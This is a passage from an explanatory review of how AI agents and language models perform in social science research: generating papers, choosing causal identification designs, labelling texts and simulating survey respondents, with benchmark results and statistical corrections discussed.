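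In a 2025 follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers did not know where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which eliminated the lead the AI ideas had held as proposals. The models are now well out of date, so the result is no longer a good measure of AI capability. But it exposed a more general problem, which is that an idea can seem new because nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work.

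The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) leaves both the literature review and the choice of research question to AI agents. From January to April 2026, agents at the University of Zurich produced 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies around the world. For each paper, an agent picked a policy question, chose a design, downloaded and analysed public data, and wrote the manuscript. The project releases everything, including failures. According to Zampa, a language model compares the papers in pairs, and a rating system ranks them by their wins and losses. The comparisons also include papers from two leading economics journals, which Li reports win 82.9% of the time.

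A highly ranked paper can still be wrong, so the project's Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott used an AI verifier to check the first 1,000 papers. According to the passage Cowen quotes, all of them contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the main result.

The accuracy of that count depends on the verifier. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured recall, the share of true errors that a verifier detects. Recall rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model in July 2026, eighteen months later. The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Recall also does not measure false alarms, which would make 842 too high. The count is not directly comparable with Refine's finding of grave errors in one in ten human-written papers,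 because Refine used a different procedure and referees had already approved those papers.

An error check cannot show whether a paper was worth writing. Li tried to separate the quality of ideas from that of their execution, using 912 APE papers and 41 human ones. A language model condensed each abstract and introduction into a paragraph that gave the question, gap, identification strategy and claimed contribution, but no results. Two more models, trained on past publication decisions, estimated the probability that each idea was exceptional, which averaged 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. Another model scored the execution out of five, giving the human papers 4.38 on average and the AI papers 3.84. The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the difference in quality.

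That percentage is just 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps, and it does not explain why AI papers lose matches. Execution scores predict a paper's rank in the tournament better than idea scores do, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.22. Li's idea score also covers the identification strategy, not only the research question. The models that produced it were trained on the prestige of journals, mostly in management research, and all 41 human papers came from prestigious journals. Those papers had passed a severe selection that the APE papers never faced. Zampa suggests comparing AI papers with a wider range of human work, including rejected papers.

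Li and SnyderBench both find agents weak on ideas, but they disagree about design. Li's scorer gave the AI papers 3.69 for identification and the human papers 4.41, whereas SnyderBench's graders preferred the designs of 2026 models. Differences in set-up may explain this, since APE's agents had to make their designs work with available data and were compared with human papers published in 2025 and 2026. A researcher who likes an agent's proposal should therefore check that the data exist before committing to it, because automated runs can also settle on questions that nobody can feasibly answer.

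### Whether agents narrow the range of questions

Even competent papers could serve a field badly if they all addressed the same kind of question. Li found that 74% of the APE papers used difference-in-differences, against 24% of the human ones. This design compares how an outcome changed where a policy took effect with how it changed elsewhere over the same period, so it needs a policy with a clear starting date and places the policy didn't cover. An agent that tends to use this design might study whether a rule that sent refugees to certain towns changed local support for benefits, but would be less likely to study how decades of immigration have changed people's idea of who belongs in a welfare state.

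The heavy use of difference-in-differences may come more from APE's procedure than from the models. Li suggests that models have learned the design as a standard template, but also notes that APE's procedure searches for natural experiments and policy changes, which favours it. The same models might produce a more varied set of papers if a researcher gave them different instructions.

Zampa measured how crowded each paper's topic is within economics. A program turned each abstract into numbers that represent its meaning, and Zampa calculated how close each paper was to its 100 nearest neighbours among about 1.67 million economics abstracts. AI papers did better on crowded topics. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with 45 more points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 83.1). Against an otherwise equal opponent, 45 points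 raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

For human papers the estimate was only 10.8 points, with an interval from −34.3 to 56.0. Zampa takes the contrast as suggestive evidence that agents work better on familiar topics, and not merely that the AI judge prefers those topics. But the human interval includes 45, so 41 human papers are too few to rule out the same pattern among people.

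The finding concerns how well agents perform on crowded topics, not how often they choose them. Selection could still narrow the range of topics studied. If researchers generate many papers and keep those that score best, those papers will tend to be on crowded topics, even if the agents began with a wide range of questions.

### Whether an agent can produce a new theory

Zhang argues that agents struggle with theoretical originality. On this view, a model trained on existing texts can combine their ideas but cannot add one of its own. Two well-known sociological theories illustrate this kind of originality. In 1973 Mark Granovetter proposed that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for finding a job, because friends tend to know the same things. In *Durable Inequality* (1998), Charles Tilly argued that inequality lasts when organisations attach rewards to paired categories,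 such as citizen and foreigner, and insiders keep valuable opportunities for themselves.

An agent could easily combine the two. It might propose that immigrants have few acquaintances among citizens and so never hear about good jobs, that citizens then see them as dependent on benefits, and that support for benefits falls as a result. A researcher could test this hypothesis, but its main ideas come from Granovetter and Tilly. The sceptic claims that an agent could produce such combinations indefinitely without arriving at an original insight like Granovetter's.

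Scholar-skill can't settle the matter, because Zhang designed it to recombine existing ideas. It picks one of more than 25 existing theoretical frameworks and then derives hypotheses in a fixed form, in which one thing affects another through a mechanism under certain conditions.

One reply to the objection that AI only recombines existing ideas is that most social scientists do the same, so the objection would disqualify them too. Granovetter drew on earlier mathematical studies of networks and on psychologists' work on balance in relationships. Tilly combined Marx's idea of exploitation with Weber's account of how groups exclude outsiders. Most published papers are less ambitious and apply an existing theory to a new case.

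The sceptic can answer that Granovetter interviewed people who had recently changed jobs as well as reading the literature. This is a good objection to relying on an agent that only reads, but an agent that analyses new interviews or survey data can also find a pattern that no existing theory predicts. It is less clear whether the agent would recognise the pattern as important.

Mathematics offers stronger evidence that a model trained on existing texts can produce new results. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes mathematicians' shock as AI tools prove one long-standing conjecture after another, including a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids. Nobody had those proofs before, and a proof can be new even when each of its steps is familiar.

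An AI system's success with mathematical proofs is limited evidence that it can develop social theory. Software can check a proof, so a system can make thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that passes. Researchers can test parts of social theories, such as the prediction that people hear about jobs from acquaintances, but the tests are slow and rival theories often fit the same data. In one study of immigration, 73 teams reached different conclusions about a single hypothesis.

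No test settles whether a social question is worth asking. That depends on what people care about, what they would do differently if they knew the result, and sometimes whether later researchers build on it. Two people could accept the same estimate of immigration's effect but disagree about whether or why it matters, because one thinks a welfare state should serve only citizens and the other thinks it should serve all residents.

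Proof checkers don't measure importance either. Mathematicians considered the Navier–Stokes problem important long before AI worked on it, so the proof is evidence of an original answer to a question that people chose. A social scientist given a new theory by an agent can check the theory's logic and test its predictions, but still has to persuade others that it explains something they need to understand.

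## Choosing an identification strategy

Suppose that some regions of a country open reception centres for refugees, and 66% of their residents later say in a survey that they favour generous unemployment benefits. The effect of the centres is the difference between that 66% and what the figure would have been in the same regions and year without them. Statisticians write the average effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the outcome with the policy, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E stands for an average. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each region.

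Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because different causes can produce the same data. Support may be high because contact with refugees made residents more generous, because generous regions volunteered to host centres, or because a strong local economy encouraged both. Even a survey of every resident in the country could fit all three explanations. To choose among them, the researcher needs information about how the regions came to have centres, which an identification strategy supplies as an assumption. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates identification from estimation. Identification establishes whether the data could reveal the effect under the stated assumptions, and estimation then calculates it.

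### Lotteries and trends

A randomised experiment needs the fewest assumptions. If the government drew lots to decide which regions got a centre, the two groups of regions would be alike on average, even in ways nobody had measured, and the difference between their average outcomes would estimate the effect. A researcher can compare the groups' recorded characteristics to check that the lottery worked. The researcher still has to assume that the centres did not change opinion in the regions without them, for example through national news. If the centres changed opinion everywhere, no region shows what support would have been without them, and no test on these regions alone could rule out such a change.

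Governments rarely make such decisions by lottery. Difference-in-differences instead uses the change in regions without centres to estimate how regions with centres would have changed had the centres not opened. Suppose support rose from 60% to 66% in the regions that opened centres (the treated regions) and from 58% to 61% in the comparison regions. The estimate is (66 − 60) − (61 − 58) = 3 percentage points. The treated regions started two points higher, but this does not matter because the design compares changes, not levels.

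The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the centres, support in the treated regions would also have risen by 3 points, to 63%. Researchers usually plot earlier years to see whether support had been moving in parallel in the two groups. Suppose the plot shows that, over an earlier period of the same length, support rose 2 points more in the treated regions. If that difference had continued, support there would have risen by 5 points without the centres, so only 1 point of the 6-point rise exceeds the earlier trend.

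The figure of 1 is also right only if the earlier trend would have continued. If the treated regions had been rising faster because of a campaign that had since ended, the effect might be closer to 3. If their lead was growing at an increasing rate, the effect could be zero or negative. Data from before the policy cannot show what would have happened without it. Finding no significant difference between the earlier trends does not prove they were parallel, because a small survey may be unable to detect a difference.

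An agent can do some of this work by following rules, but other parts take knowledge of the case:

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Subtract one change from the other | A rule |
| Plot support in earlier years | A rule |
| Test whether the earlier trends differed | A rule, plus a judgement about whether the data could have revealed a difference |
| Pick comparison regions | Knowledge of the regions |
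| Explain why the treated regions opened centres | Knowledge of the case |
| Judge whether an earlier trend would have continued | Knowledge of the case |

The reason for opening the centres matters most. If national officials put them wherever army barracks stood empty, the choice probably had little to do with opinion on benefits. If regional governments volunteered after left-wing parties won elections, voters there may already have been moving towards more generous benefits. An agent can often find the reason in newspapers and government reports, but not if officials never wrote it down, and a plot won't show it either.

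### Cutoffs and instruments

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a numerical threshold. Suppose the law required a centre in every town with at least 10,000 residents. A town of 10,050 people is probably much like a town of 9,950, so a jump in support at the threshold estimates the effect for towns of about that size. The design assumes that nothing else affecting support jumps there. A researcher can check whether incomes or voting records also jump, and whether suspiciously many towns report populations just under 10,000. These checks can't cover factors that nobody recorded. Knowing the law helps too, since towns above 10,000 might also receive a bigger welfare budget.

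An instrumental variable changes who receives a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. In one of the studies that Sawarni and colleagues use, Alexander Coppock and Donald Green examined whether voting is habit-forming. Voters and non-voters differ in many ways, so simply comparing them would be misleading. Coppock and Green instead used a 2007 campaign that mailed letters to randomly chosen households around the November municipal elections. Suppose the letters raised turnout by 8 percentage points in November and by 2 points in the primary the following January (these numbers are invented). If the letters affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, then voting in November raised the chance of voting in January by 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percentage points. That estimate applies only to people whom a letter persuaded to vote in November, so economists call it a local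 average treatment effect.

The data can confirm that the letters raised turnout in November, but not that they affected the January outcome only through voting. Economists call this second assumption the exclusion restriction, and it could fail if some people kept the letter and remembered it in January. The calculation also assumes that the letters put nobody off voting. If the instrument wasn't assigned by lottery, the researcher also has to argue that it is unrelated to the confounders.

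When none of these designs is available, researchers usually control for the confounders they have measured and assume that these include all the important ones, which no test can confirm. Brady and Finnigan took this approach when they controlled for the employment rate.

### The right kind of design with the wrong details

The benchmark of Sawarni and colleagues contains 174 causal questions, drawn from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. A model receives the question, the dataset and a description of the variables. It has to state its design in full, including the treatment, outcome, control variables and the exact quantity it is estimating, and then produce an estimate. The design and the estimate receive separate scores, so that a coding mistake does not look like a mistake about causation. GPT-5.3 usually recognised the kind of design that the original researchers had used,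 but it got every detail right much less often:

| Published design | Questions | Right kind of design | Every detail right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Control for measured confounders | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Randomised experiment | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 174 | 81.0% | 37.9% |

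Two of the low scores look worse than they are. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 wrongly called the quantity it was estimating a local average treatment effect. The term means something different, but many applied researchers use it loosely, and the wrong label need not change the estimate.

The low score for measured confounders comes mostly from 24 questions about one programme of home visits to infants, where GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised experiment and used no controls. Sawarni and colleagues blame the word "assignment" in the questions. But the original programme did randomise families, and a version of its data that is popular in teaching removes some of them to break the randomisation. GPT-5.3 may have answered from memory of the programme rather than from the description. Without those 24 questions, it chose the right kind of design 94% of the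 time and got every detail right 44% of the time.

The other errors matter more. In a study of parliamentary gender quotas and health spending, GPT-5.3 chose difference-in-differences, as the original researchers had, but left out the country characteristics they had controlled for. Another study tested whether growing up with sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Families with many daughters may differ from other families, so the researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is nearly random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 picked the right treatment and outcome but compared the men directly, with controls, and so didn't use the nearly random variation that had made the study credible.

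A researcher who looked only at the estimates would have noticed few of these problems. GPT-5.3's estimate fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval in 83.3% of questions, but its design was fully correct less than half as often. Some of the design errors presumably had little effect on the estimate, and other faulty designs may have produced a close estimate by luck.

The questions also contain hints. The one about voting habits asks for the effect on people "whose November 2007 turnout is changed by the study's experimental encouragement", which anyone trained in econometrics would recognise as a description of an instrument.

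*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models less information. For each of 744 published policy studies, it supplied only a description of the policy, its setting and the aim of the research. The model had to propose the design, the variables and the groups to compare without seeing any data. The main results cover 74 studies published in 2025, which the models were less likely to have read in training. GPT-5.1, the best model working alone, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% for the type of design.

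That second score is poor, since a program that always answered "difference-in-differences" would have matched the published design in 42 of the 74 studies, or 57%. The comparison is rough because the scoring allows partial credit. Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a team of seven agents, including one that invents data to try the design on and another that criticises the results. STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665, mainly by improving its choice of outcome and control variables. The score for the type of design rose only to 51.5%, though it reached 65.0% when STRIDES ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

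### What a wrong design does to the result

With real data, nobody knows the true effect, so it is hard to tell how much error a poor design introduces. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) therefore used artificial data in *CAUSALVERIFY*. (This Zhang is Yonghong Zhang, a finance researcher, not the sociologist who built scholar-skill.) For each of 23 real studies, they created an artificial dataset with the same causal structure and computed a reference estimate from it. Nine models read a description of each study, committed to a design before seeing any data, and then wrote code to carry it out.

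The models recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of runs. When the team substituted the reference design and technical conventions, such as the method for standard errors, that share rose to 51.5%. Design therefore matters a great deal, although the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the conventions. The remaining failures partly reflect the set-up, because a limit on response length cut some answers short and the models could use only a few software libraries.

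The reference designs, which Claude agents drafted and an author approved, are also open to some doubt. On the last two of six datasets built later, all of the improvement came from the two Claude models. The design score changed even more. Under the strictest reading, only 12.3% of the models' designs had no critical mismatch with the reference. That share rose to 74.9% after reviewers dropped mismatches on points that the study descriptions had left open, so most of the apparent errors were disagreements over details the models could not have known.

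A separate test used 100 artificial datasets. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% still failed, even though the scoring accepted any estimate within 50% of the reference value. Agreement between two models doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either. In an early trial, models from two companies both returned 5.075 when the reference value was 1.428.

### Whether a result carries over to another place

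Choosing comparison regions requires a sense of how places differ. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested a related ability, though not study design itself. They extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals, each with a description of its setting, and asked 19 models to predict whether a study had reported a positive, negative, mixed or non-significant effect.

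In one task, models saw a finding from one setting and had to predict a comparable finding from another. For example, they were given a result on insurance subsidies in China's Jiangxi province and had to predict the result for CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange. Their average accuracy was 74.75%, but repeating the first study's answer every time would have scored 70.12%. In the 124 pairs where the two studies disagreed, accuracy fell to 44.27%. Seeing the first study made the models less accurate on those pairs, since they scored 55.81% without it.

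Individual models differed widely from these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6% of the conflicting pairs right. Such pairs were also hard for three economists who tried a small sample of the questions. They scored 47.2% on them, while the commercial models scored 36.3% on the same questions.

Models were least accurate at predicting effects that were not significant, at 19.16%. This matters for immigration research, where most estimates are close to zero. An agent that predicts an effect for every policy might take a null result as a sign of a flawed design and try another one.

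### Agents that propose and criticise assumptions

A model can write a fluent defence of an assumption without any evidence for it. One response is to have a second agent attack the assumption. *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for instrumental variables. One agent proposes five instruments, and another proposes five confounders. One critic then considers whether each instrument could affect the outcome other than through the treatment, and a second considers whether it is related to the confounders. An instrument is kept only if both critics accept it. Ordinary software tests whether the instrument predicts the treatment, since the data can confirm this.

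The debate over rainfall as an instrument shows why critics are useful. Economists used rainfall to study how economic activity affects civil conflict, reasoning that drought hurts farmers whatever the politics. Later researchers objected that rain may affect conflict in other ways, for example by flooding roads and stopping troops from moving.

Sheth and colleagues tested five causal questions for which researchers had once used an instrument that others later discredited. GPT-4o proposed the discredited instrument for four of them. When the team gave the discredited instruments to the critics, which also ran on GPT-4o, the critics accepted only one. o3-mini proposed all five, and critics running on it accepted two. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models perform, but each model was clearly better at rejecting a bad instrument than at avoiding one in its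 own proposals.

However, the critics may partly have been repeating published objections. A faculty economist who read the system's output found the reasoning generally sound, but noticed that the instruments it accepted were often no more valid than the ones it rejected, only broader and less debated. Researchers hope the system will find new instruments, but a new instrument could pass simply because nobody has criticised it yet.

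Sheth and colleagues therefore added a statistical check that compares the effects estimated with two instruments. The gap between the estimates was roughly half as large for the system's instruments as for variables picked at random. That is mildly reassuring, but two instruments can agree because they share a flaw. For example, if both reflect how rich a country is, both will pick up the effects of wealth.

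Agents can also audit a design that a person has chosen. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which checks difference-in-differences studies of policies such as carbon prices. Such policies are hard to evaluate because they overlap, are introduced in stages and have effects across borders. ARGUS looks for evidence on eleven points, including parallel trends, whether people reacted before the policy began, and whether other policies started at the same time.

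To test ARGUS, the team (again led by Yonghong Zhang) wrote a short, sound study and planted one flaw at a time. ARGUS, running on GPT-4o, caught 8 of the 11 flaws, while a keyword search caught 2. ARGUS missed three cases in which the team had deleted the relevant evidence, because it found no passage to assess and so gave no rating.

ARGUS had more difficulty with real papers, giving no rating on about 40% of its checks across 26 economics papers. Two annotators also rated five of these papers. On the 33 points in those five where ARGUS gave a rating, it was harsher than the annotators on 25 and more lenient on none. It often retrieved a passage that was only loosely relevant, failed to find the evidence there, and reported a high risk. Nobody has yet tested it on actual climate-policy papers.

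A more capable model might remove many of these false alarms, but ARGUS would still assess only the evidence that a paper reports. It does not check whether a test for differences in earlier trends had enough data to detect them, and it cannot discover an unreported reason for adopting the policy. This kind of audit is useful for deciding which assumptions to ask the researchers about.

### What published papers cannot test

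Most of these benchmarks take their questions from published studies, which a model may have read during training. Holding back recent papers, as Shi and colleagues did, only partly helps, because working papers often circulate for years before publication. Descriptions of studies can also give away the answer. CausalVerify reviewed 18 of its real-paper descriptions and found that more than half contained the identification argument or the results.

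It is unclear how much this inflates the scores. Lee and colleagues found that commercial models could recall the bibliographic details of the source paper for 22.7% of the questions they checked, but recall was not robustly associated with answering correctly. The home-visit questions suggest that memory can also hurt performance when a model recalls the famous version of a study but is given different data.

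A second limitation would remain even if models had no memory of the papers. Every question comes from a study whose design worked well enough to publish, so the model can assume that a good design exists. Researchers cannot assume this, because most ideas for an instrument fail, and sometimes the correct conclusion is that the available data cannot answer the question. Some of the 73 teams that studied immigration reached that conclusion. Neither CausalReasoningBenchmark nor InterveneBench includes a question where that is the right answer, so an agent that always proposes a design could score well on both and still mislead researchers when no good design exists.

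Published designs are also imperfect answer keys. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several designs may be defensible for one question, but their benchmark accepts only one, so a model would lose marks for proposing a better design than the original researchers used.

### Choosing the design or only vetoing it

Zhang, the sociologist, holds that the researcher must choose the identification strategy. An agent can write working code for a difference-in-differences analysis and state its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether trends would have been parallel in the case at hand, and that judgement "is not in the code". *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a paper on statistical inference, describes a similar division of labour in practice, in which the researcher poses the question and outlines the design, and the agent inspects the data and writes the code.

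The opposite position is that agents already design studies better than most researchers, so people should keep only a veto. Its best support is SnyderBench, whose graders usually preferred the designs of 2026 models to those of a leading political scientist. Supporters could add that the low benchmark scores come from models that newer ones have overtaken.

The benchmarks don't show whether the claim about most researchers is true, because none of them included a broad sample of researchers doing the same design tasks. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation tournament doesn't show this either. According to Zampa, its judge was told to reward credible identification and penalise violated assumptions, but the human papers that usually won were from top journals and so don't represent the work of typical researchers.

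Even if agents are better on average, a veto protects a study only from faults that the reviewer can see. A reviewer can use it to stop a study or tone down its claims, as happened to health-insurance studies in HLER, a research system with human approval points, but not to supply a better design that the agent overlooked, such as the one based on the sex of a younger sibling. Using a veto well also takes much the same knowledge as choosing the design. For example, a reviewer who does not know why some regions opened refugee centres has no good grounds for approving or rejecting the comparison.

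The two positions are therefore closer in practice than they sound. Agents should propose designs, probably more than a researcher would think of alone, and they can run every check the data allow. Before seeing any estimate, the researcher should write down why the treated group received the treatment and what would probably have happened to it otherwise, and then ask an agent to find evidence against that account. For a well-documented lottery, this takes a sentence, and leaving the rest to the agent carries little risk. For the refugee centres, it might take a week of reading and a few calls to regional officials. If the researcher still can't explain why the centres were put where they were, the paper should not present the 3-point estimate as an effect.

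## Turning texts, interviews and simulated people into data

A statistical design needs numbers, but much of what people think about social policy exists only as words in speeches, letters and interviews. To turn those words into data, someone has to define a concept, such as support for social policy, and then apply the definition to every text. Language models can apply a definition to thousands of texts at little cost, so researchers can easily delegate that step and barely notice that they have put too little work into the definition.

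### What counts as support

Suppose a survey asks people to write about unemployment benefits, and one person writes, "Raise them, but only for people who have paid in." A researcher who defines support as wanting higher spending would count this answer as support, but one who defines it as wanting benefits for every resident would not. In a study of how immigration relates to support for benefits, the choice of definition could change the result, because recent immigrants have had little time to pay in.

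In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same 3,249 texts using five published definitions of a protest. The share of texts that counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%, depending on the definition and the model. One definition requires three participants and another requires fifty, so a dozen people outside a school would count as a protest only under the first.

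The team also reworded some definitions without changing their rules. Rewording changed 6% to 12% of the protest labels, while switching to a rival definition changed 40% to 47%, so the models were responding to the rules and not just the phrasing. The team had deliberately included borderline cases, so definitions would probably matter less in an ordinary sample of news.

The right definition depends on the research question, so a more accurate model can't settle the choice. A study of small local grievances needs the low threshold, and a study of mass unrest may need the high one. An agent can still help the researcher decide by applying several definitions, which would be expensive with human labellers, and listing the texts whose labels differ. Reading twenty of those texts is a good way to discover that a definition is vague.

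Models also apply definitions inconsistently. Mamaev and colleagues used two definitions of assassination that differed only in whether the victim had to die. Any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, yet models rejected 5% to 10% of the texts they had accepted under the stricter definition when they applied the looser one. When Claude Sonnet 5 labelled possible fake news, it tended to give all 50 claims in a batch the same label. On a second run with the same prompt, all 50 labels in one batch changed. Those claims were single sentences that lacked the facts needed to apply the definition.

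### How labelling errors reach the estimate

To label a text, a researcher sends the model a definition, the text and a list of permitted labels. The model generates a label, and a program records it. The researcher doesn't need to train the model, so every rewrite of the prompt creates a new labeller.

A model that labels answers equally accurately in two groups can still understate the difference between them. Suppose 50% of the written answers in towns with few immigrants support generous benefits, against 30% in towns with many, and a model labels 90% of the supportive answers and 90% of the others correctly. For every 100 answers from the first group, it misses 5 supportive ones and wrongly counts 5 others as supportive, so the measured share is still 50%. In the second group, it misses 3 and wrongly counts 7, so the measured share is 34%. The measured gap is therefore 16 points instead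 of 20.

Now suppose that sarcastic praise of benefits is more common in the second group, and the model takes it literally. It wrongly flags 20% of the unsupportive answers there, or 14 per 100 instead of 7:

| | Few immigrants | Many immigrants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Model is 90% accurate in both groups | 50% | 34% | 16 points |
| Model also misreads sarcasm in the second group | 50% | 41% | 9 points |

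If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 86.5%, but more than half of the true gap disappears.

Labelling errors can also exaggerate an effect. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate, but made most of their errors in one of the groups, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. You therefore can't tell from an accuracy score how wrong the final estimate is, or in which direction.

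### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models relabel the texts, using several prompts for each task. They then used the human labels and each set of model labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

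The model labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and hypotheses where they showed none. Labels from GPT-4o, which did best, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

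A dishonest researcher could easily have gotten a desired result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of the two produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models only lowered this to about 70%.

Part of the 31% comes from the 0.05 cut-off. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count this as a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be nearly the same. Errors were most common near the cut-off, but many occurred far from it. The researchers dropped texts on which the human labellers disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. The models they tested are old and had to answer within 20 tokens (fragments of words), too few to reason before answering, so current models may well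 do better.

Yang and Wang did not repeat that study, but they found the same problem in two others, partly with newer models. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils. Human graders had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44. When Yang and Wang had eight models score the essays with the same rubric, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight models' scores showed a benefit, but the difference would matter to a school deciding whether the programme is worth its cost. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not produce the estimate closest to theirs.

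The other study concerned Russian state television. Human labellers had found that its coverage tended to credit Russian officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this finding, while labels from others suggested that the coverage tended to blame officials for bad news. A researcher who used only one model would not have known that the result depended on the choice of model.

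### Correcting the errors with a hand-labelled sample

Researchers can correct a model's errors by having an expert label a random sample of the texts. In the example, suppose an expert labels 500 answers from each group. In the second group, the expert finds that the model wrongly added about 14 answers per 100 and missed about 3, so the model's share is about 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from 41% gives 30%. In the first group the errors cancel out, so the share stays at 50% and the gap returns to 20 points.

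This method is called prediction-powered inference. For a simple share or average, the formula is:

corrected share = average model label in all texts + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because the model's average in a random sample has the same expected value as its average in the whole collection. On average, the two cancel and leave the expert's average.

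Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, apply the same idea to regressions and call it design-based supervised learning. The researcher supplies the model's labels for every text, the expert's labels for a sample, and the variables of interest, such as the level of immigration in each town. A statistical program learns from the sample to predict the expert's label, and then computes a corrected outcome for each text:

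Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is the predicted label and Y is the expert's label. R is 1 if the expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability of sending that text to the expert. A text that the expert did not label keeps its predicted label. If the expert labels 100 of 10,000 texts, π is 0.01, so the program multiplies each prediction error in the sample by 100 to represent the texts that nobody checked. The researcher then uses Ỹ as the outcome in the regression.

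With enough data, the corrected estimate approaches what the researcher would have found if the expert had labelled every text, and its 95% confidence intervals are valid, however biased the model's labels are. The only requirement for the sampling is that the researcher knows each text's probability of selection and that none is zero, so an expert can't just pick interesting texts. In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, model labels that were 78% accurate produced intervals that contained the true share of misinformation less than 1% of the time. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels raised this to 96%.

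Precision still depends heavily on the expert's work. In the example, if the collection is very large, the corrected share for the second group has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.0 using the expert's 500 labels alone, so the model improves precision only slightly. In the first group, where the model makes fewer errors, it reduces the standard error from about 2.2 points to 1.4. To match that without the model, the expert would have to label 1,250 answers instead of 500.

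Baumann and colleagues found that correction reduced false positives but missed more real differences than simply mixing human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. Egami and colleagues, by contrast, found that correction usually improved on expert labels alone, reducing the typical error by 14% in a study of bills in the US Congress. The two studies differ on how much the model adds, but in both the expert labels protect against wrong conclusions, so a researcher with a fixed budget should pay for those first.

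It also matters whether the expert checks each group separately. A researcher who pooled the two groups would find that the model overstates support by 5.5 points on average, and subtracting that from both shares would leave the gap at 9 points. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a similar failure with labels for online conversations, where correcting for validated error rates did not remove the bias. It recommends that the human-labelled sample cover the parts of a conversation the researcher wants to compare.

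Correction brings the model's results into line with the expert's, so it can't repair a definition the expert got wrong. Mamaev and colleagues add that sometimes the expert has no true label to give. If a definition requires fifty protesters and a news report doesn't mention the size of the crowd, someone has to set a rule for handling such reports, and that rule becomes part of the definition.

### Simulated respondents

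Researchers can also ask a model to answer a survey as if it were a particular person, a method called silicon sampling. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced it in 2023 by giving GPT-3 short demographic backstories. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), they reproduced the distribution of opinions in a long-running survey of American voters. A later team used two-hour interviews instead of backstories. Its simulations predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85% as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own earlier answers.

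A model may reproduce the results of an old survey from its training data, as it may with published studies. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by registering its predictions before the survey took place. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents and had it answer 22 new questions as each resident. A fresh sample of 1,161 residents then answered the same questions.

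The team tested whether the simulation could rank the questions, for example from highest to lowest average answer. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column compares two random halves of the human sample, which shows how much agreement was possible.

| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
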